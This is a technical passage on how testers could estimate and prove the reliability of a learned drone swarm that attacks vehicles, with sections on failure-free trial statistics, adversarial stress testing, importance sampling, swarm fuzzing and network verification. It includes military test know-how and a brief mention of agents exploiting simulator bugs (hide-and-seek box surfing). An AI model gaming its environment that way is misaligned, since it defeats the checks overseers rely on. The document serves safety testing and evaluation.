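
Testers who have seen n clean missions want to rule out high values of p. By convention they often work at 95 per cent confidence, which means rejecting any value of p that would produce such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

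n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 1 in 100, this comes to 298.1, so the testers need 299 clean missions. For 1 in 1,000, they need 2,995. When p is small, the number is approximately 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p.

At three missions a day, 299 missions take about a hundred days, which might fit into the schedule. The larger number of missions takes two years and nine months and requires 59,900 drone sorties. If six drones dive into vehicles on each mission, it also destroys almost 18,000 drones. Testers could save most of them by having each drone pull up just before impact, but then they wouldn't see how the drones behave in the last second of an attack.

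A few dozen missions are still worth flying because they expose common faults. If a fault occurs in one mission out of twenty on average, 59 missions have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it. But a swarm that makes a mistaken attack once every 33 missions on average, the earlier figure for open country, will more likely than not complete twenty missions without one.

Requiring a trial with no failures can also reject good swarms. A swarm with a true failure rate of 1 in 200, half the permitted rate of 1 in 100, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 missions without a failure. The testers could decide in advance to allow one failure, but they would then need 473 missions. They can't start again after each failure and report only the set that went well. A swarm with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 has a 5 per cent chance of passing one set of 299 missions, but more than a 20 per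 cent chance of passing at least one of five sets.

Engineers have known about this problem for a long time. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examined programs that control things like aircraft and nuclear reactors. Such a program might need a failure probability no higher than one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, testers would expect to wait about 1.14 million years for a single copy to fail once, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

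The example swarm has a much easier target. Butler and Finelli call a system's reliability "low" if it fails more than once in 1,000 hours. A swarm that fails once in 1,000 half-hour missions fails once in 500 hours, so even 2,995 missions without a failure would not show that its reliability is better than "low" on their scale.

Developers sometimes hope to get around this by fixing each fault they find and extrapolating from how quickly failures become rarer. Butler and Finelli applied such a model to data from six programs. Even if the model were exactly right, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take 45,000 to 680,000 years, depending on the program. The extrapolation would be even less reliable for a learned policy, because retraining can introduce new faults while removing old ones.

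The best-known version of the argument is *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study of self-driving cars by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock. American traffic killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the same formula, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

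Measurement is still useful. Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the reliability levels engineers can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". For the example swarm, 1 in 100 is about the weakest level a reviewer could accept, and a ten-month programme could not show much better.

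### Why twenty drones are not twenty trials

The flights of drones in the same mission are not independent trials, because the drones carry the same network, fly over the same ground in the same light, and react to each other. A developer who is short of time might still propose counting each flight separately, so that 150 missions with twenty drones would yield 3,000 trials. That would be enough to show that fewer than 1 drone sortie in 1,000 ends in a mistaken attack only if the drones made mistakes independently.

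Let m be the number of drones and r the correlation between any two drones' results. The average of the m results has a variance of σ²[1 + (m − 1)r]/m, where σ² is the variance of a single result. An average of independent results would have a variance of σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent trials that one flight is worth:

effective sample size = m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

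If r is 0.5, a flight of twenty drones is worth 20/10.5, or about 1.9 independent trials. The 150 missions are then worth about 286 trials instead of 3,000, which makes the result roughly ten times weaker:

| Correlation r | Independent trials per flight | What 150 clean missions show about each drone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Fails less than 1 time in 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 10.3 | Less than 1 in 510 |
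| 0.2 | 4.2 | Less than 1 in 210 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | Less than 1 in 96 |
| 1 | 1 | Less than 1 in 51 |

Flying a bigger swarm would barely help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand drones would count as no more than two independent trials.

Testers cannot measure r directly from trials without failures, because there are no failures to compare. They could estimate it from near misses, for example by counting how often two drones both come close to classifying the same tractor as an armoured vehicle. This estimate is rough, since serious errors may be more closely correlated than small ones. The formula is also exact only for the variance of an average, so combining it with the rule for failure-free trials gives an approximation.

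For most legal and military purposes, the right unit to count is the whole flight, with each mission as one trial. A reviewer wants to know how likely a mission is to end with a drone hitting a bus, and which drone does it matters little. Counting missions also removes the need to estimate the correlation between drones, and it captures failures that no single drone commits, such as four drones attacking the same tank beside a house. Counting individual drones makes more sense for a narrow engineering question, such as how often the network mistakes a tractor for a tank. Testers can then send one drone at a time past many different tractors.

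Whole missions can be correlated too. Ten missions on one afternoon share the weather, the test range and the habits of the people driving the target vehicles. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the ten provide about as much information as 3.6 independent missions, and 299 missions flown ten to an afternoon provide about as much as 107. Testers would therefore learn more by spreading the missions over more days, several sites and different seasons.

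### Trials have to match the conditions of use

These calculations are reliable only if the trials are a representative sample of the conditions in which the swarm will fight. If they are not, the answer can be badly wrong even when the arithmetic is correct.

If 290 of 299 test missions take place over empty desert, where the swarm never fails, and nine take place near farms, where it fails on average once in ten missions, the swarm has a 39 per cent chance of finishing with a clean record. Testers could then report a failure rate below 1 in 100. If commanders used the swarm mainly near farms, it would fail about ten times as often as the report suggested.

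Spreading the missions evenly across kinds of terrain gives a more honest picture but a weaker result for each one. If a state runs 30 missions in each of ten kinds of terrain without a failure, it has used 300 missions but shown only that the failure rate in any one terrain is below about 9.5 per cent. If it approves the swarm for a single kind of terrain, it can run all 300 missions there and, if none fails, show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100.

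Conditions also change during a mission. Butler and Finelli point out that if the probability of failure varies over time, testers have to estimate it separately for each period, which takes even more testing. The example swarm may well become riskier in its last ten minutes, when several drones have been lost and the rest are low on battery. A trial that ends after twenty minutes because all the targets have been destroyed provides no evidence about that period.

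An enemy who adapts causes more trouble than an unrepresentative test range, because the enemy gets to choose the conditions. Say the swarm fails in 1 mission in 1,000 normally, but in half of all missions when vehicles are parked in a particular pattern. That pattern never comes up in the trials. If the enemy discovers it and uses it in a tenth of missions, the failure rate becomes

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.0509

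or about 5 per cent. The swarm is now fifty times as likely to fail, although its network has not changed. This is roughly what happened to the simulated runner in the experiments by Gleave and colleagues.

Testers can hire a red team to act as the enemy and let it change tactics between missions. But the failure rate they measure applies only to that red team, with the time and information it had. Running more missions against the same tactics doesn't solve this, because a real enemy may try something else. It is more informative to report how long a skilled red team needed to find a serious weakness and what it knew about the network. Surviving six months of attack by people with a copy of the swarm's weights is much stronger evidence of robustness than surviving an afternoon of attack by people without one.

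### Getting more from fewer missions

Testers have several ways to economise. Changing one condition at a time is wasteful, so they can use a designed experiment, which varies several conditions at once in a pattern that lets them separate the effects afterwards. Three conditions with two settings each have eight combinations, but four missions are enough to cover every pair of settings:

| Mission | Time | Radio | Terrain |
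|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Open |
| 2 | Day | Jammed | Farms |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Farms |
| 4 | Night | Jammed | Open |

If the drones behave badly on missions 2 and 3 but not on the others, farms are the most likely cause. The number of missions saved grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two settings each have 1,024 combinations, but six missions can cover every pair of settings from different conditions.

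The table contains no mission that combines night, nearby farms and a jammed radio, so a swarm that fails only when all three coincide would pass. This is a particular worry with a learned policy because, as Mi and colleagues found, its output can change abruptly after a small shift in position. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), the conditions and scenarios an autonomous system may encounter could easily number in the billions to trillions. The guidebook adds that machine learning components may have no underlying physical model that consistently predicts their outputs, so testers cannot safely infer results for conditions between those they tested.

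A designed experiment can show which conditions affect the swarm's performance, but a few missions cannot establish that it rarely fails. Four missions without a failure show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the swarm fails less than about 53 per cent of the time.

The guidebook also recommends sequential designs, in which the results of each batch of tests help to choose the next. If the drones hesitate near a barn, the testers run the next batch near barns. This is a good way to find faults quickly, but because the tests concentrate on trouble spots, their results will usually overstate how often the swarm fails in ordinary use. The testers would still need a separate set of representative missions to estimate the ordinary failure rate.

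Another way to save money is to start with a small swarm. Flying 100 missions at each of four swarm sizes (two, five, ten and twenty drones) takes 3,700 sorties, while flying all 400 missions with twenty drones takes 8,000. Small swarms also endanger fewer people on the test range if something goes wrong, and they are enough to reveal many faults in sensing and flight control.

Twenty drones can interact in many more ways than two, because they form 190 pairs instead of one. Coordination can also collapse suddenly as a group becomes denser, as it did on Yamaguchi's grids. Testers flying fewer drones can match the density of the full group by shrinking the box. Five drones in a box of 2 km by 2 km have 0.8 square kilometres each, the same as twenty in the full box. Each drone still has fewer neighbours to respond to, though, so missions with five drones should not count towards a failure rate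 for twenty. A 2025 report by CNAS, a Washington think tank, raises the related concern that technical measures of modules and systems may not correlate directly with operational performance. The same report suggests adapting the Pentagon's test safety policies to uncrewed systems, which put lives at risk in a different way from crewed ones. If that made each flight cheaper, testers could fly more missions at full size.

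A Bayesian estimate can save missions by giving credit for earlier evidence. It begins with a prior, which describes how plausible each failure rate seems before the trials, and updates it with the results. If every rate from 0 to 1 starts out equally plausible, then after n clean missions the probability that the rate is below x is

1 − (1 − x)ⁿ⁺¹

For x = 0.01, this reaches 95 per cent after 298 clean missions, almost the same as before. Suppose the swarm's developers have already flown it in another region, and the testers count those flights as 200 clean missions. They then need 98 more. If they give the earlier flights a quarter of that weight, counting them as 50 clean missions, they need 248 more.

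So the figure of 150 missions depends on a judgement about how relevant the earlier flights were, and the developer has a stake in the answer. Official testers may also be poorly placed to make that judgement. Seif, Sonanis and colleagues (2024) observe that different organisations develop and test the Pentagon's AI systems, and that many testing methods from AI research are inadequate for its programmes as a result. The testers may not know how the developer chose the earlier flights or whether it left out any bad ones. They should decide how much weight to give those flights before the trials begin, and publish the result for several weights. Reviewers can then see how much they are relying on the earlier flights, for instance if the swarm passes only when those flights count in full.

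### Official guidance for testers

The most relevant official document, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), largely does not address this problem. The manual, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which checks whether they work under realistic conditions of use. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, and its applicability section excludes reinforcement learning until procedures for testing it mature.

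The example swarm's policy comes from reinforcement learning, so the manual's procedures do not apply to it. Because the manual applies to autonomous systems in general, an official could argue that the procedures still cover the swarm as a whole, but testers would have none for the component that makes the decisions. Directive 3000.09 still requires the swarm to pass tests, even though the manual does not explain how to conduct them. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual with its original date and no recorded change.

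Testers could still borrow the manual's requirement for an independent test dataset that shares no examples with the training data and that the developers never see. For the swarm, this would be a set of secret scenarios with terrain and vehicle layouts that were not in the simulator. Each scenario would become less useful once the testers explained a failure to the developers, who might then train the network on that scenario.

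The manual also tells testers to document unexpected or emergent behaviour, and to account for possible differences between models trained on the same inputs. It requires live-fire tests to include attempts to deceive the AI and to poison its data. It sets no minimum number of trials or level of confidence, but each test plan must define its own criteria for adequacy, such as how closely the test data resemble the operational environment.

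The 2025 guidebook is broader, covering machine learning without excluding reinforcement learning, but it is advice rather than a directive. It covers developmental testing, which helps engineers find and fix problems before operational tests. Its central point is that no single method can produce enough evidence, so testers need to combine analysis, simulation, formal verification and live tests. It also warns against replacing live tests with simulation. The advice is sensible, but it leaves open how much each kind of evidence should count.

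*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), an earlier National Academies study for the Air Force, credits the service with 75 years of rigorous testing and treats how to achieve "sufficient confidence" as a central question. According to Federal News Network, the study found that the Air Force lacked the processes and infrastructure to test AI with nearly the rigour it demands of other weapons. The study's press release, *U.S. Department of the Air Force Must Invest in Artificial Intelligence Development* (Blatt, 2023), called for immediate and sustained investment in areas including test and evaluation.

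The Pentagon has since cut the office that independently checks operational tests. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had risen to 45 by September. The cuts eliminated the directorate responsible for emerging technologies. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, shows that the group overseeing land warfare programmes went from 19 positions to 4 and had only 5 in January 2026. That group might well be responsible for a swarm that attacks armoured vehicles.

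The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some came off the list because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, so the staff cuts don't explain the whole drop. A fast-moving swarm programme might never get onto the list. In February 2026 the list included only 15 of roughly 110 efforts using the middle tier of acquisition, a route for fielding weapons quickly. Defense News notes that GAO found a greater risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but no confirmed case.

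Missions flown in service could eventually provide far more evidence than any test range if someone records what the drones attack and checks it afterwards, but that may not happen. When GAO surveyed officials working on ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

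## Searching for failures in simulation

Testers can fly far more missions in a simulator than on a test range. If one simulated mission takes a minute of computing, a thousand computers can run 2,995 missions in three minutes, which would take two years and nine months on the range. But random missions are still a slow way to find rare failures, because nothing goes wrong in almost all of them. According to *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025), the number of random runs needed to estimate a failure rate p grows in proportion to 1/p. To get a standard error of 10 per cent of p, testers need about 100/p runs. For a failure rate of 1 in 1,000,000, that is 100 million missions, or ten weeks on the thousand computers.

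Directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three goals: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The methods it surveys treat the system as a black box, so testers only need to supply conditions and observe how the system behaves.

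A single rule, that no drone may release its weapon outside the box, is enough to show how these methods would work on the example swarm. Here, a release is the moment a drone triggers its warhead. A geofence would block releases outside the box, so the testers switch it off in the simulator to see what the network does by itself.

### Falsification

In falsification, testers search for one run that breaks the rule. They supply a simulator, the rule, a list of disturbances with limits, such as wind speeds, message delays and vehicle routes, and a score for how close each run came to breaking the rule. For the box rule, the score could be the shortest distance from any release to the edge of the box, with distances outside the box counted as negative. A mission whose closest release to the edge was 310 metres inside scores 310, and one with a release 12 metres outside scores −12.

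This kind of score is called robustness. Testers often compute it from a rule written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Corso and colleagues give the example of a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

One common search method, simulated annealing, works like this:

1. The simulator runs a mission with random disturbances, and a program computes the score.
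2. The program changes the disturbances slightly and runs the mission again.
3. If the score falls, the program keeps the change. If the score rises, the program usually discards the change but occasionally keeps it, which helps it get out of dead ends.
4. The search ends when the score drops below zero or the testers run out of computing time.

Suppose the first mission scores 310. Moving one vehicle's route closer to the edge lowers the score to 140, and making the vehicle faster lowers it to 35. Adding a one-second message delay then lowers it to −12, because a drone chases the vehicle over the boundary. The search outputs these three disturbances, which the testers can replay.

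The search can get stuck where every small change raises the score, even though a violation exists elsewhere. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) used rules that simulated annealing broke in 55 to 90 per cent of attempts, so the search missed an existing violation in the other 10 to 45 per cent. The researchers chose the rules to fall in this range, so the figures aren't typical, but they show that one search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no violation exists. Five independent searches, each with a 45 per cent chance of missing the violation, would all miss it less than 2 per cent of the time. But testers can't do this calculation for a violation that nobody has found, because they don't know how likely each search is to miss it.

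A poorly designed score also makes the search less effective. A mission with no releases has no distance to measure, and if all such missions get the same score, the program cannot choose between them. Even a search that works well may keep returning to one problem. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that falsification tends to converge on a single failure, such as the most severe one.

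### Adaptive stress testing

Falsification might find a violation that occurs only in unlikely conditions, such as a freak storm. Adaptive stress testing instead looks for the most likely route to a failure, so it needs a model of how probable each disturbance is, in addition to the simulator and the rule.

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method as training an adversary by reinforcement learning. For the example swarm, the adversary would choose the gusts, message delays and vehicle movements at each step, and receive the logarithm of their probability as a reward. It would get a large bonus if the mission ended with a release outside the box, and otherwise lose more points the further the swarm was from breaking the rule. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the adversary with the highest total has found the most probable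 route to a violation.

Suppose the swarm breaks the rule after either one violent gust, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000,000, or three ordinary events, which each have a probability of 1 in 20. The gust adds ln(0.000001), or about −13.8, to the adversary's reward. The three events add 3 × ln(0.05), or about −9.0, so the adversary learns to choose them. Their combined probability is 1 in 8,000, which makes them much more relevant to a reviewer than the gust.

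Lee and colleagues used the method on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of impending collisions. They received it as a compiled program whose internal state they could not see, so their adversary controlled only the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. A state buying a foreign swarm could test it similarly even if the seller withheld the weights, provided the seller supplied a copy of the policy that runs in a simulator.

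Lee and colleagues searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found near-collisions in 18. In several of these, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the pilot took to respond to a warning. The researchers could not determine whether near-collisions were impossible in the other 82 encounters or the search had missed them. The encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble, and the adversary was designed to make them worse, so 18 per cent is not an accident rate. In about six million other simulated encounters, a later version of the system had fewer than two near-collisions per 10,000.

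They also ran two simulators in parallel, one with ACAS X and one with the older system it was meant to replace, and rewarded the adversary for finding failures that occurred only with ACAS X. More recently, *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) took up adaptive stress testing for maritime systems.

The method's main weakness for a swarm is the probability model. Lee and colleagues used a model of aircraft encounters based on extensive radar data from across US airspace. Nobody has comparable data on how tank crews drive when twenty drones are hunting them, so testers would have to guess many of the probabilities. An enemy who knew about a weakness in the swarm would also trigger it on purpose, however low its probability in the model. Testers could partly solve this by assigning probabilities only to weather and technical faults and letting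 the adversary choose enemy actions without penalty.

### Importance sampling

Falsification and adaptive stress testing find failures without estimating how often they occur. Importance sampling estimates the rate by simulating dangerous conditions more often than they arise in real missions, then giving each failure less weight to compensate. The formula is

P̂ = (1/N) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · F(xᵢ)

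Here N is the number of runs, and xᵢ stands for the disturbances in run i. The probability of those disturbances is p(xᵢ) in real missions and q(xᵢ) in simulated ones. F(xᵢ) is 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a vehicle flees towards the edge of the box in 1 real mission out of 1,000, and the swarm releases a weapon outside the box in a tenth of those missions and in no others. The true failure rate is then 1 in 10,000, so a thousand random missions would most likely contain no failures.

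The testers instead make a vehicle flee in half of their thousand simulated missions. About 50 of those 500 missions break the rule. Each of these failures gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is

50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001

which is the correct rate. Its standard error is about 14 per cent, and random simulation would need more than half a million missions to be as precise.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) points out that the result depends on whether q includes every condition that leads to failure. Suppose the drones also lose their position signal in 1 real mission out of 500, and half of those missions break the rule. If the testers never simulate this, their estimate will stay at 1 in 10,000, and nothing in the results will show that the true rate is eleven times as high.

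Simulating signal loss too rarely is hardly better. If it occurs in only 1 simulated mission out of 10,000, each resulting failure has a weight of 20. About 95 per cent of batches of a thousand missions would contain no such failure, and their estimates would be much too low. A batch with one would give an estimate of about 2 per cent, which is far too high. Very large weights are therefore a sign that an estimate may be unreliable. Corso and colleagues describe remedies such as capping the weights or combining the estimate with one from ordinary random runs.

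The ideal q would generate only failing missions, in proportion to how often each occurs, but testers would already need to know the failure rate to calculate this q. In practice, they start with a rough q, see which runs fail or come close, and shift q towards those conditions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling* warns that the estimates become less stable when failures lie in several separate regions. A failure that every earlier search missed may also be missing from q, so an estimate with a small margin of error can still be badly wrong.

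### Searches on hand-written swarms

Much of the work on finding failures in drone swarms has used fuzzing, which feeds a system large numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers for ordinary software often try to run as much of the program's code as possible. This doesn't help much with drone software, which repeats the same loop, so a few tests run most of its code. It would help even less with a neural network, which typically performs the same calculations whatever its input.

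*SWARMFLAWFINDER* (Jung, Ahad and colleagues, 2022) introduced extra drones to disturb a swarm, measured how much each one affected the swarm's behaviour, and used the result to choose the next test. It tested four hand-written algorithms for 24 hours each, with 4 to 15 drones. A mission failed if a drone in the swarm crashed or the swarm took more than twice its usual time. The search found 42 flaws, and the developers acknowledged all of them.

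Many of the fixes changed ten lines of code or fewer. However, two fixes for one algorithm conflicted, and the researchers had to adjust the settings by hand to make both work together.

SwarmFuzz (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) searches for cases in which false position data on one drone causes another to crash. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) reports an extended study of two hand-written algorithms with five, ten and fifteen drones, using 100 missions for each combination of swarm size and position error. The original version of SwarmFuzz found failures in 21 to 74 per cent of missions with the first algorithm but none with the second.

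The researchers then built another tool that used a different method to choose which drones to disturb. It found failures in 61 to 100 per cent of missions with the second algorithm and in 28 to 94 per cent with the first. The second algorithm was therefore the more vulnerable of the two, although it had seemed immune in the earlier tests.

The choice of search method also made a large difference within a single algorithm. In one set of missions with five drones, the original tool found failure-causing disturbances in 49 per cent of missions, and a random search found them in 8 per cent. There were no collisions without a disturbance.

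Later work brought swarm fuzzing closer to falsification and to learned policies. *RSFuzz* (2024) guides its search with a robustness score for the whole swarm. *Automated Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Multi-Robot Navigation Systems* tests two collision-avoidance algorithms, one of them learned, in two simulators and on small real drones, and reports five design flaws.

### Searches on learned policies

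In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) tested groups of two to six learned agents in four simple games. In one game, Simple Spread, the agents have to cover a set of landmarks without colliding. The researchers compared choosing starting positions at random with using a genetic search, which combines and alters the positions that gave the worst results.

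They also tried a filter called DisQ. Each agent in these games estimates how much reward is still to come. The agents train on a shared reward, so their estimates should roughly agree. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, the agents may be about to coordinate badly. DisQ runs a test only if the estimates disagree by an unusually large amount at the start.

The table shows some of the results for agents that shared one network, as the drones in the example swarm do. A run counts as a failure if its reward falls below a threshold, which the researchers set so that about 5 per cent of random runs would fail.

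| Game | Random | Genetic search | Genetic search with DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker Listener, 2 agents | 1,250 of 25,000 (5%) | 2,012 of 25,000 (8%) | 619 of 3,395 (18%) |
| Simple Spread, 4 agents | 1,250 of 25,000 (5%) | 6,795 of 24,995 (27%) | 1,318 of 4,998 (26%) |
| Simple Spread, 6 agents | 1,250 of 25,000 (5%) | 1,297 of 25,000 (5%) | 184 of 3,353 (5%) |
| Knight Wizard Zombies, 2 agents | 1,307 of 25,000 (5%) | 1,422 of 25,000 (6%) | 513 of 9,789 (5%) |

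Directed search found failures more than five times as often as random testing in one case and gave almost no benefit in others. In the zombie game, starting positions explained only 0.4 per cent of the variation in reward, so a search that varied only those positions had little influence on reward. Similarly, testers who varied only where vehicles start would probably miss a failure of the example swarm that depends on jamming in the twentieth minute.

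DisQ would not work on the example swarm because it needs separate estimates to compare, and the swarm's training uses a single second network to estimate the whole team's prospects. Gross and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A genetic search would still be usable because it doesn't need the estimates. But testers should have it look for broken rules instead of low rewards, because the reward doesn't reflect harm that its formula leaves out.

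Much of the other research tests one agent at a time. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five fuzzing methods with random testing on a car climbing a hill, a two-legged robot and a simulated self-driving car. Random testing did better than many of the fuzzing methods on simple tasks, but guided search became more important as the tasks got harder. The example swarm is much more complicated than any of these systems, so guided search seems worth trying, with a batch of random tests for comparison.

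A search may find the same problem hundreds of times, so the number of failures it finds can be a misleading measure of its success. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) presents a search that looks for variety as well as failure. It found up to 83 per cent more distinct failures than an earlier tool in a self-driving car, and up to 40 per cent more in a parking agent.

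### What an empty search shows

If testers simulate 3,000 random missions and no drone releases a weapon outside the box, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate in the simulator is below 1 in 1,000. If a search program chose the missions, this calculation is invalid because they are not a random sample. Most of them might have been in one corner of the box. Unless testers have some idea of what the search covered, finding no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate.

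Corso and colleagues describe a measure of coverage called dispersion, the radius of the largest region of possible disturbances that contains no tests. For two disturbances, each on a scale from 0 to 1, a 10-by-10 grid of tests leaves only small gaps, but the same spacing for ten disturbances would require 10 billion tests. Gusts, delays and vehicle movements that change every second for half an hour amount to thousands of disturbances, so no realistic number of tests would leave only small gaps.

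*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) found that failures of learned agents clustered in blocks, but that some were isolated points. A coarse set of tests could easily miss these points because they can fall in the gaps between tests.

A more practical approach is to test the search itself by planting faults, which is called mutation testing. *FairTest* (2026), which looks for unfair outcomes among learned agents, lists several existing tools for mutation testing in reinforcement learning. For the example swarm, testers could train 20 faulty policies that each fire outside the box under different circumstances. Finding no failures in the real policy is fairly reassuring if the search catches 19 of the faulty ones, but means very little if it catches only 6. Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones, so even a good result doesn't prove that the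 real policy is safe.

### Validating the simulator

A simulated failure rate is evidence about real missions only if the simulator reproduces the conditions that make the swarm fail. If it leaves one out, running more simulated missions makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error.

Testers can check the simulator against live missions. At six attacks per mission, fifty live missions with inert warheads produce about 300 releases. Testers then simulate the same missions with the recorded wind and vehicle routes, and compare how far each release was from the edge of the box. If the real drones release their weapons 60 metres closer to the edge on average than the simulated ones, the simulator overstates this distance. Testers should then doubt any simulated release only 40 metres inside the box, because the real one might fall outside it.

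A simulator that matches ordinary missions well can still be wrong about the rare ones that matter most. Testers should therefore recreate some of the simulated failures over an empty range, repeating each several times because small differences between runs can grow quickly. If 24 out of 30 failures recur, the simulator is probably reasonably accurate under those conditions. If only 3 recur, the search may mostly have found bugs in the simulator. A program that searches for violations can exploit such bugs, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did when they learned to surf on boxes.

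Recreating simulated failures can't reveal failures that the simulator doesn't contain. To find those, testers can check whether the simulator reproduces each surprise from the live trials. They should also use a second simulator, preferably from a different team, because the policy has learned to do well in the developer's simulator and may depend on that simulator's errors.

To use this evidence, reviewers should know which conditions the testers checked against live flights, but they don't need to understand the simulator's equations. If all the comparisons took place over open desert in daylight, the simulated failure rate for farmland at night is little more than a guess. The reviewers could limit approval to the conditions the testers have validated, or ask for more flights.

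### Using the failures that turn up

Defenders of directed search can reply that coverage matters only when a search finds nothing. A single mission in which the swarm fires outside the box disproves the claim that it never does, however few other missions the testers tried. This reply is convincing if the failure could also happen outside the simulation.

Checking whether a policy could have avoided a failure can be difficult, because some simulated tasks are impossible. Kang and colleagues therefore counted a failure only if another, independently trained policy succeeded under the same conditions. The check is simpler for the box rule because a drone can always obey it by not firing. Testers still need to confirm that the wind, vehicle movements and faults in the scenario are physically possible.

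Engineers can use genuine failures to improve the policy. Kang and colleagues found that retraining on discovered failures made most agents more robust, and that it worked best when the failures were varied. They also used the failures to train monitors that detect dangerous situations, typically with more than 95 per cent accuracy.

A developer may have a reason not to search hard. Once a search finds a violation, the state can no longer argue that nobody foresaw it. Reviewers should therefore ask how much computing time and which search methods the testers used, as well as what they found.

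Reviewers can also respond to a failure without waiting for a new policy. Suppose the worst violation found is a release 150 metres outside the box. Reviewers could give the network a smaller box, with each edge 200 metres inside the one the commander approved. This reduces the area the drones can attack from 16 to about 13 square kilometres. If a later search finds a release 250 metres outside the smaller box, the margin isn't wide enough.

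## Proofs and limits enforced outside the policy

A margin of 200 metres is safe only if no drone can exceed it. A search can't establish that, because the worst mission may not be among those tested. For a firmer guarantee, engineers can either prove that the network never gives a forbidden output for any input in a certain range, or add a simple component that blocks the forbidden action whatever the network outputs.

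### Bounding a network's outputs

A neural-network verifier is a program that takes a range of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, then tries to determine whether any input in the range leads to a forbidden output. It proves that none does, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time without an answer.

A network with two hidden nodes is small enough to verify by hand. Its only input, x, is a drone's distance inside the edge of the box in hundreds of metres, so x = −2 means that the drone is 200 metres outside. The network computes

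h₁ = max(0, x + 1)

h₂ = max(0, x + 2)

score = 2h₁ − h₂ − 1

and the drone releases its weapon only if the score is above zero. The engineers want to prove that this never happens up to 200 metres outside the box, which means for any x from −2 to 0.

Over this range, h₁ lies between 0 and 1, and h₂ between 0 and 2, so the score is at most 2 × 1 − 0 − 1 = 1. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the rule because it is above zero. It is too loose because it combines h₁ = 1, which occurs only at the edge, with h₂ = 0, which occurs only 200 metres outside.

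Splitting the range in two gives tighter bounds:

- From x = −2 to x = −1, h₁ is 0. The score is −h₂ − 1, which is at most −1.
- From x = −1 to x = 0, neither x + 1 nor x + 2 is negative. The score is 2(x + 1) − (x + 2) − 1 = x − 1, which is also at most −1.

The drone therefore can't release its weapon at any position in the range. These two calculations cover infinitely many positions, which no number of test flights could do.

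Many real networks use nodes called ReLUs, which compute max(0, …). Each node's output is either zero or positive, so a verifier may need to consider up to 2ⁿ separate cases for a network with n ReLUs, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases for 300. Verifiers are practical only because they can usually rule out most cases without examining them.

### What verifiers can handle

The best-known early success was with ACAS Xu, the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its developers explored replacing a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which listed the best manoeuvre for each situation, with 45 small neural networks that fit into 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten rules on these networks, each of which had 300 ReLU nodes. One rule was that a network must never report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and directly ahead. The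 paper proved this rule for all 42 networks to which it applied.

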